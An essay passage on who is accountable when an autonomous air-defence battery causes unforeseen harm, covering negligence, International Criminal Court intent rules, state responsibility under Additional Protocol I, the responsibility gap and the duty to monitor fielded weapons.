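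People who field a weapon may foresee a harm even if they did not predict the behavior that causes it. Suppose a battery with no limits on area or ammunition fires at falling wreckage, and one of its interceptors lands on a village. Nobody predicted that it would mistake wreckage for an attack. But the people who fielded it knew that it might fire without good reason, since testing had not ruled this out, and that its interceptors would come down somewhere. Courts often reason similarly in negligence cases, where a defendant who could foresee the kind of injury may be liable even if it happened in an unexpected way. Officials who put the battery beside a village without those limits would be answerable for the deaths, because they knew the danger and could easily have taken precautions.

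War crimes under the statute of the International Criminal Court normally require intent and knowledge, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict a reviewer over an attack that the reviewer neither wanted nor expected. Additional Protocol I, however, makes a party to a conflict, such as a state, responsible for all acts committed by members of its armed forces. That party may owe compensation for violations even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

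The hardest case is one in which everyone took reasonable care. The army tested the battery thoroughly, verified its monitor and set tight limits, but the battery still shot down a friendly jet because of a combination of conditions nobody had imagined. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the pilot's death. Critics of autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap, and they have a point, because if a soldier had fired, a court could at least have examined that decision.

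However, this case also involved a human decision months earlier, when the officials chose to expose people to a risk that testing could not remove. They can be answerable for that choice even if they are not to blame for the outcome, which means explaining what they knew, why they thought the risk was justified and what they did to limit it. If they signed an assurance case that listed the remaining doubts, they could not later say that the tests had excluded such behavior.

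Once the battery has shot down the jet, the behavior is no longer unforeseen. If the army keeps the same software in service without fixing it or tightening its limits, the officials responsible will have a much weaker excuse the next time. Because knowing about a fault weakens their excuse, officials have a reason not to look closely at the logs, so the duty to monitor has to begin before the first incident. An official who fields a weapon without arranging for anyone to monitor it should not be able to use the resulting ignorance as a defense.
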